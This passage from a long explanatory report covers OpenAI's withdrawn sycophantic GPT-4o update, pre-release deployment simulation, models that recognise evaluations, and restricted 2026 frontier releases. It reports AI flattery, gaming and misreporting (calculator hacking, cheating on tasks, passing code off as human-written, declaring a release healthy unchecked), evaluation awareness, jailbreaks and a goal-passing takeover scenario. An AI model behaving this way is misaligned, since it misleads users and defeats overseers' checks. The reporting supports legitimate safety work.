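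The June repair for closed lanes was mostly tuning, because it changed what the software recognised and how it ranked hazards. A second failure doesn't prove that the design is wrong, because the causes in April and May were partly different and the autumn incidents may have had yet another. But if Waymo again finds that its cars overlook cones or drive around them to avoid something else, it should consider rebuilding the system, for instance by feeding in live closure data from road agencies as a boundary that the car may not cross.

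Either way, the third return to freeways needs stronger evidence than the second. In June, only nine days passed between the first installations and the return. As with the insurer's approvals, Waymo would need 299 encounters without a failure to bring the upper bound on its failure rate below 1%. Each encounter would have to involve a new closure, and several cars passing the same cones on one night should count as one encounter. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, who could collect this evidence while keeping the car out of the work zone.

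Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It has not published a pass mark or a timetable. On 30 November Waymo was still working on the remedy.

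## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. The company's evaluations and a small user test had favoured the update, although some expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI had no count of flattery, whereas Waymo could count its failures because its cars broke a written traffic rule when they entered closed lanes. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days after the rollout started. It has since measured flattery before a launch, and in 2026 it described a way to forecast a model's behaviour by replaying old conversations. That method also helps with a newer problem, which is that models can often distinguish tests from real use.

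Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case Bloomberg reported, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

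### What changed in training

GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. In the last step of training such an update, the model writes answers to prompts, and several reward signals score each answer on, for example, whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

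The April update combined several changes involving user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

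An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. The primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If w is the weight on users' ratings, each reply's total reward is

(1 − w) × primary score + w × user rating

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
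|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two changes each moved 20% of the weight to users' ratings, each would pass if tested alone, because the honest reply would still score higher than the flattering one. Together, the changes would teach the model to flatter. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, but the example shows why a team has to test the combined model as well as each change.

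### The checks before release

OpenAI tested the combined model, starting with offline evaluations, which score answers to fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also ran safety evaluations on it. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one.

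| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including those on behaviour | None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy |
| Expert spot checks | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style |
| Safety evaluations | OpenAI gives no separate result | They dealt mostly with malicious users, and with questions on subjects such as suicide and health |
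| Small A/B test | Users seemed to like the model | It measured approval and usage |
| Approval | OpenAI launched the update | It gave most weight to the users' positive reactions |

OpenAI does red teaming and tests for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, only on its most advanced models and risky new products. It expected this update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance.

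The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The A/B test had served as a canary release, but its measures could not detect sycophancy. If people like being flattered, a sycophantic model gets more thumbs up and more use, so a larger test would only have increased confidence in the wrong conclusion. The training had also rewarded the model for thumbs up, so the test partly checked whether the model had learned to get them.

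A short test also misses effects that take time. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may give a thumbs up to a reply that encourages a decision and later regret that decision, but the rating won't reflect the regret.

### Why the numbers outweighed the testers

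OpenAI says it had to choose between launching an update that had done well in evaluations and an A/B test, and withholding it because of some testers' subjective impressions. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". Neither account names the person or committee that made the decision.

The testers' objection was vague, and they had no sycophancy score to support it. The release process also gave them little power, since only the safety evaluations were meant to block a launch. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

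There is a reasonable case for discounting such impressions, since experienced testers may dislike any change of tone, and a company that waits until nobody feels uneasy will rarely release anything. How much weight a warning deserves depends on how often the same testers have raised false alarms, which OpenAI has not reported.

Even a fairly unreliable warning can justify a delay, though. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. In 100 updates they would object to eight faulty ones and 27 sound ones, so an objection would mean a 23% chance of a serious fault (8 out of 35). The A/B result should hardly have lowered that figure, because users would probably have liked the model whether it was helpful or just flattering. Leaders seem to have weighed the good A/B result against the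 testers' unease, even though it was weak evidence about whether the update had a serious fault.

OpenAI could also have checked the testers' impression by having a small team write 100 messages in which users describe bad plans or mistaken beliefs, then compare the old and new versions' replies without knowing which was which. That might have taken a few days, and there was no obvious urgency. When testers and measurements disagree, a company should find out what the testers noticed before deciding which to believe.

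### The withdrawal and the promised changes

OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This form of tuning took effect quickly. On Monday OpenAI started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

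Changing the instructions was a sensible stopgap, but it could not replace the rollback. OpenAI later acknowledged that system prompts affect a model's output less than changes in training do. The rollback was quick compared with the other cases, but it could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

On 2 May the company promised to:

- approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds to block it, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good;
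- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process;
- give more weight to spot checks, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- check more thoroughly whether models follow its published principles of behaviour;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The clearest evidence of adoption comes from the sycophancy measurements in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). One score, where lower is better, is based on messages that resemble real use and could provoke a bad reply. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052. OpenAI's A/B tests now also measured sycophancy, in addition to users' approval. In early tests of GPT-5, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o.

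OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. This addresses the cause more directly than an instruction, but it makes the offline result less independent. If the same kind of grader scores the model both in training and before release, the model may learn to avoid only the flattery that the grader detects and keep the subtler kinds. Human readers who had no part in the training could check for this.

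In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance. It compared the August version of ChatGPT's default model with an update launched on 3 October, so by then OpenAI had published safety results for at least one update to a model already in use.

There is less public evidence that behaviour can now block a launch. OpenAI published GPT-5's sycophancy results without a pass mark, so readers can see that the model improved but not what score would have blocked its release. The most important promise was to stop a launch on qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good. A system card for a model that passed cannot show whether OpenAI would keep that promise.

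### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

A test for sycophancy helps only once somebody has thought of sycophancy. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation instead looks at how an unreleased model responds to what people ordinarily ask. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced it in June, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

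1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, without identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Other AI models grade each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies becomes the forecast.
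5. If OpenAI releases the model, researchers run the same graders on real conversations and compare the rates with the forecast.

The method resembles shadow mode in that users never see the new model's replies, but it uses conversations that are already over, so nobody can answer those replies.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

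Comparing the forecast with the outcome improves on the process of April 2025. When a developer publishes a predicted rate before launch, outsiders can check it, and repeated errors show where the developer's tests are weak. OpenAI has used the results to inform release decisions, but it has not published a forecast rate at which it would hold a model back.

### Where the 92% comes from

OpenAI used the simulation to forecast whether the rates of nine kinds of disallowed content would rise or fall across three changes of model, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then to GPT-5.2 and then to GPT-5.4. In 13 of these 27 forecasts, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and OpenAI reports that the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%). OpenAI's older method, which uses conversations chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, was right in seven of the 13 (54%).

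The result depends on which forecasts are counted:

| Forecasts counted | Simulation correct | Older method correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| All disallowed content | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

The direction of a change matters mostly when the change is large, but before a release, the people deciding can only tell which changes are predicted to be large. According to the published rates, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in ten of them, or 83%. That is still good, and it is a fairer guide to how far to trust a warning before release than the accuracy on changes that turned out to be large.

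Thirteen cases is also a small sample. Even if the cases were independent, 12 correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy of 64%. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the results, and all four forecasts were right. The other nine cases are reconstructions of earlier releases. The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the launch, but they improved the simulation and revised the forecasts after it, still without seeing the results.

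Predicting the size of a rate is harder. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat a naive forecast of no change in only 11 of the 20 categories, and it did no better on average. But among the 11 categories with large changes, it beat the naive forecast in eight.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The forecast rate from the simulation was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences that engineers can reduce between the simulation's software and the real product. They also say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

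### What a replay can miss

Sycophancy, the failure of 2025, is not among the 20 categories. The closest is emotional reliance, which covers replies that encourage harmful dependency or manipulate the user. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, slightly below the previous model's 12.6, so someone deciding on the release would have expected a small improvement. The actual rate was 32.1, more than double the previous model's.

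One possible reason for the error is that the simulation generates a single reply, while dependency can grow over many exchanges as the user responds to the model's warmth and the model responds in turn. This may not be the explanation, because the researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in early experiments. But a replay can't show how a person's behaviour changes over weeks with a new model.

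The method also can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. With hundreds of millions of users, such a failure could still happen many times a day. New kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common than that before the auditor can find them reliably. In the GPT-5.4 study, the threshold in real traffic was about one in 35,000 replies, assuming the auditor would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample.

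The conversations come from the past, so they reveal little about what people will ask of a more capable model. Graders can also miss a fault that nobody has described to them. The researchers established only after GPT-5.1's release that the auditor would have found calculator hacking beforehand. That result is encouraging, but it covers just one fairly common fault.

The simulation would probably have exposed GPT-4o's flattery if OpenAI had given it a grader that checked for flattery, because the fault was common, appeared in ordinary conversations and was often visible in a single reply. Without such a grader, detection would have depended on whether the automated auditor classified excessive praise as misbehaviour. The auditor might have done no better than OpenAI's testers, who sensed that something was wrong but did not identify it.

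Outsiders can apply the method only with poorer data, because the real conversations are private. Williams and colleagues tested it on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check of a developer's figures.

### Models that recognise tests

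Replay has a further advantage over purpose-written tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs of one of the institute's alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网.

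A model can consider this possibility and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% does not mean that 96% of the results are wrong. Anthropic's audits came closer to measuring an effect. Investigators who examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 judged that in 43% of the audit transcripts it had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because decision-makers need to know whether the test results make the model look better or worse than it is.

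*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. When the instructions included a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. The same sentence reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's could let a model pass a gate it would otherwise fail.

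OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long agent tasks, both in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and false descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in ordinary work. Evaluators therefore can't correct for a model's recognition that it is being tested by lowering every score slightly.

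Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones (according to OpenAI), and at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The model's reasoning also mentioned being under an alignment test in between 1.2% and 26.8% of samples from conventional alignment evaluations, compared with 0.018% in real use.

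These results come from GPT-5.2, and newer models may detect clues that it missed. For instance, an older model wrote the earlier replies in each replayed conversation, and a newer model might recognise that their style differs from its own.

Agents that use tools are harder to deceive, because a realistic replay has to include the files, websites and error messages they would encounter. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, so the OpenAI team had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original session, a copy of the code and records of past responses. When a judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The sessions were internal coding work by OpenAI's staff, for which the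 team had the full state of the code. Few outside evaluators could reconstruct a customer's systems so completely.

Replay also can't show how a model would act in situations that have never come up. Ordinary conversations contain few chances to steal a password or sabotage a safety experiment, so evaluators still have to invent such situations, and the model may recognise that they are invented.

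## Restricted first releases of frontier models in 2026

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in steps during 2019. In February it published the smallest of four versions and withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the two middle sizes in May and August and the largest in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published a replica of the largest version.

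In 2026 the fear was that models would be used for hacking, and developers could demonstrate the danger before release. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic said its safety policy had not required this limit. In June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners and said the US government had asked for the limit.

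| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability behind the limit | Finds unknown software flaws and writes working attacks | Finds flaws and the building blocks of attacks |
| Restricted release | 7 April | 26 June |
| General release | 9 June, as a successor with new safeguards | 9 July |
| What came in between | Work on safeguards, while partners repaired software | Further government tests and changes by OpenAI |

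### Mythos Preview and the head start for defenders

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. It found nearly all such flaws without human guidance.

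Defenders and attackers need the same skill, so Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. Its 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, but only for defensive security work.

Before the launch, outside groups, including government bodies, tested the model for dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, but acknowledged weaknesses in its evidence. The model had reached the top scores on many of the most objective tests, so the company had to rely on noisy trends and the impressions of staff who used it. Late in the evaluation, the company had also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

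By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026). The model rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 91% as real and 62% as high or critical, so the model was much better at finding flaws than at judging their severity.

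Repairing flaws took longer than finding them. Of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, 75 had a patch, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Many of the reports were recent, and the usual deadline is 90 days.

This phase showed how much defenders could gain from the model, but did not test whether it was safe to release to the public. The partners were selected organisations with their own software to protect, and they used the model without the cyber safeguards a public version would need. Anthropic planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable model from its Opus series.

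### Fable 5, its release and its recall

On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general release. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and called its safeguards robust enough. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) remarked on how quickly the company had moved from a handful of users to a public version.

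The safeguards must have taken more than a week to build, and Anthropic says it doubled the staff working on them in the month before the launch. But it had not said in advance how strong they had to be, so outsiders can't tell whether they had reached a fixed standard or Anthropic had settled for what was ready.

Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to trusted partners. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When a classifier detects one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes another classifier for work that would speed up the development of frontier models elsewhere. With this design, Anthropic could release most of the model's abilities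 and hold back the most dangerous ones.

Anthropic paid outside hackers to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. They found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test, so a longer test might have found one.

Three days after the launch, the US government used its powers over exports to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

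Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the ban to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave that last task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. If that result is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. This is the right comparison to make before a recall, because every model on the market probably has some narrow jailbreak. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and a published government test would have been more convincing.

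Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure covers only the technique the classifier was built to stop, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Fortune, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

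Restricted access to the riskiest abilities no longer looks like a step toward general release. In September, Fable 5.1 was open to everyone while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October, Anthropic set up three tiers of access for security professionals, who apply for the tier that suits their work.

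### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. GPT-5.6's flagship version, Sol, was the company's strongest model for cybersecurity. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol found bugs in the browsers Chromium and Firefox and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete attack on its own under the conditions tested. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the top level in its safety framework. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the company treated all three versions as "High", the level below, for both cyber and biological risk.

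OpenAI had shown the government its plans before the launch, and the government asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed, but objected to this process becoming the norm. It also gave its own reason for releasing the model in phases, saying that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

Accounts differ on whether the government was only informed of who had access or could refuse each customer. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners received access through Amazon's cloud service.

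Before the preview, OpenAI had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100 chip, or about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Human experts from outside firms also attacked the safeguards before and during the preview.

OpenAI also used the preview to learn how often pausing answers for misuse review would obstruct legitimate work. When a classifier suspects misuse in a high-risk case, it can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. Use by twenty partners can show reasonably well how often this disrupts legitimate work, but it reveals little about misuse because the government and OpenAI picked the partners for their low risk of misuse.

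The Commerce Department approved the public launch after CAISI ran additional tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary, the National Cyber Director and Lutnick were involved. The model went public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The quote does not specify whether the changes were to the model, its safeguards or the terms of access.

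### Who can refuse a release

At Anthropic, specialists write up what a model can do and colleagues comment. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then makes the final decision on how the model changes the company's published risk assessment. Earlier versions of the policy required Anthropic to decide which fixed safety level a model needed, but since February 2026 the policy has put more weight on the overall risk assessment. The newer approach suits a model that is too capable for its tests to measure, but it leaves more to the officer's judgement.

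The officer's determination about risk was separate from the decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes that decision only with the words "we decided" and doesn't name a person or committee.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides the work much as Waymo does for its cars. A Safety Advisory Group of employees examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders accept or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leaders, and the board can reverse their decisions.

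Outside testers have no such power. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, and the UK institute can run the tests that the developer's access allows and report what they find. Anthropic used their results in its own assessment. Anthropic has since promised the US government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, along with staff to help.

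Testers also depend on the developer for time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR had about four weeks with GPT-5 in 2025, apparently the longest documented period for a recent model. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted fewer than ten business days, although outside testing had started before it.

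President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that invites companies to voluntarily submit new models for government review before release. Ten days later, the government used export controls to stop Fable 5. When OpenAI received its own request, it therefore knew that the government might block its model if it refused. The Decoder noted in July that there were still no binding standards for releasing such models, so companies could not look up the requirements their models had to meet.

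California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is mainly a disclosure law. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Before a public release, these developers must publish a report on their assessment of catastrophic risk, their evaluations and the role of outside evaluators. They must also publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state.

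*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that California's law lets companies design their own risk management while state bodies check their claims, and that this produces evidence for later policy. The state can fine a developer that breaks these rules, but the law does not let it block a model because the report is alarming.

| Who | Power over a release |
|---|---|
| Outside testers, including METR and the UK institute | Advice |
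| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advice |
| US government, under the executive order | Advice, if the company submits its model |
| California, under SB 53 | Disclosure, with fines for breaking the rules |
| Company leaders | Refusal |
| OpenAI's board | Refusal, by reversing the leaders' decision |
| US government, under export controls | Refusal, as with Fable 5 |

The company leaders in this table also most want to launch. The government has less stake in the launch, but it used a blunt power that applied to foreign nationals, although the reported problem was a jailbreak that anyone could use. Anthropic says that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set in law and "grounded in technical facts".

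### Use inside the company is a deployment

These gates all come before a public release, but a developer's own staff use a model long before that, letting it write code, run experiments and operate on internal systems. A model that deletes data or plants a flaw in a safety test does the same damage whether or not customers have access to it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) adds the risk of theft, which begins as soon as a powerful model's weights exist. METR therefore recommends testing for dangerous abilities earlier and forecasting them before training.

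Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available for internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the launch of Project Glasswing and 15 weeks before the public got access to Fable 5. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, to gain assurance that the model would not damage its infrastructure. According to the model's alignment risk update, staff were using it heavily by April for coding, generating data and other work.

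The review lasted only a day, but it had a defined question, and the release depended on the answer. It is less clear whether the review was enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic observed involved earlier internal versions of the model. Some of those versions may have passed the review.

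Anthropic also lists failures by Mythos 5 in internal work. In one, the model reported a production release as healthy without checking it properly. In another, it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Either failure could have happened to an outside customer, but here the model was working on the systems Anthropic uses to build and check its models.

SB 53 places few requirements on this stage. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Staff may have used a model for weeks before the office receives a summary.

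*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Notes blog, argues that a safety test just before public release can come too late. If a company uses a model with unintended goals to do its AI research, the model could pass those goals to its successor. By the time the company tests a successor capable enough to take over, it has already handed over the research. *Beware delaying public deployment* therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Otherwise, the delay widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows about.

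The post acknowledges that public release gives criminals access to the model and lets rivals use it to speed up their own research. Its author considers the second effect possibly the biggest drawback, but still guesses that openness is better on balance. That guess depends on the chance that a model will help with a catastrophic attack, which the author thinks is quite low for models like Mythos. Withholding a model from the public while the company kept using it would be easier to justify if the model could help someone make a new biological weapon.

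### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Two proposals from November 2026 would delay a company's internal use of a new model. Anna Wang proposed a fixed testing period before internal use begins. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei's proposal targets the internal use that is the main concern of *Beware delaying public deployment*.

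If Amodei's rule had applied to Mythos Preview and the wait had started on 24 February, it would have ended between 25 April and 25 May. Anthropic's partners would have been using the model to repair their software before Anthropic's researchers could use it to develop a successor. The blog post similarly recommends publicly releasing models that can nearly automate AI research before using them in that research.

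A fixed period is easy to enforce, and a company can't shorten it by deciding early that everything looks fine. It would also be long enough to give outside testers the 20 business days in the EU code. But a model doesn't become safe because 90 days have passed, so the period should be a minimum, and the model should also have to meet written criteria before the company may use it.

The rule also needs a definition of "much stronger". Without one, a company could avoid the wait by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. A 90-day wait could also be a large burden. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months, its researchers would have to use the older one half the time, while competitors in countries without the rule would not have to wait.

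### Objections to restricted access and waiting

Early access favours organisations that are already powerful. Ten of the 11 outside partners at Glasswing's launch were large companies. Anthropic justifies this by saying that a flaw in their software endangers everyone who uses it. The June expansion added organisations from power, water and healthcare, and Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

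That is a better reason for the choice of first partners than for a long restriction. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will need such tools, but by June about 200 organisations had been offered them. OpenAI's preview raises a different concern. Its announcement did not limit partners to defensive work, so they could use a better general-purpose model before their competitors, although only for 13 days. Publishing the conditions for admission would let smaller organisations see why they had to wait.

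Governments also get early access, which shows them abilities that could be useful for espionage. But without that access they can't check a company's claims, and companies are left to judge their own models. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses the company of missing a deadline in its own policy, which requires it to publish a discussion of risk when it releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic published one at the launch on 7 April, but said that day that many partners had already used the model for several weeks. Whether that earlier use counted as a release depends on the policy's wording, which Anthropic interprets itself because the policy is voluntary.

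OpenAI's main objection to its own preview was that delay keeps the best tools from defenders. This applies less to Mythos Preview, because selected defenders had the model nine weeks before the public had Fable 5. Patching had also replaced finding flaws as their main constraint. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and maintainers were already overloaded, so giving the model to many more people might have produced reports faster than anyone could act on them. Organisations outside the programme had a stronger complaint, since they could not use the model to check their own code.

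The head start was also shorter than Anthropic expected. On 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. On 26 June OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. One benchmark doesn't show that the models are equally capable, but it is risky to rely on rivals being six months behind.

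Longer testing helps find rare faults, but not every kind of problem that short tests miss. If a model sabotaged one in 10,000 research tasks, a one-day review of 2,000 tasks would have an 18% chance of including a case, while 90 days at the same pace would include about 18 cases. With enough computers, a company could get the same number of cases in a day by running 90 times as many tasks.

Other faults take time to develop, however many copies of the model are running. Staff may gradually stop checking work that has usually been right, or a flaw in a training pipeline may matter only once the pipeline produces the next model. A ninety-day wait would reveal some of these faults, but it would not reliably expose a model that recognises tests and behaves well until they end. A company therefore also needs to monitor the model's work after the wait and be able to withdraw the model from the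 research it is used in.

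## The Epic sepsis model and the case for silent trials

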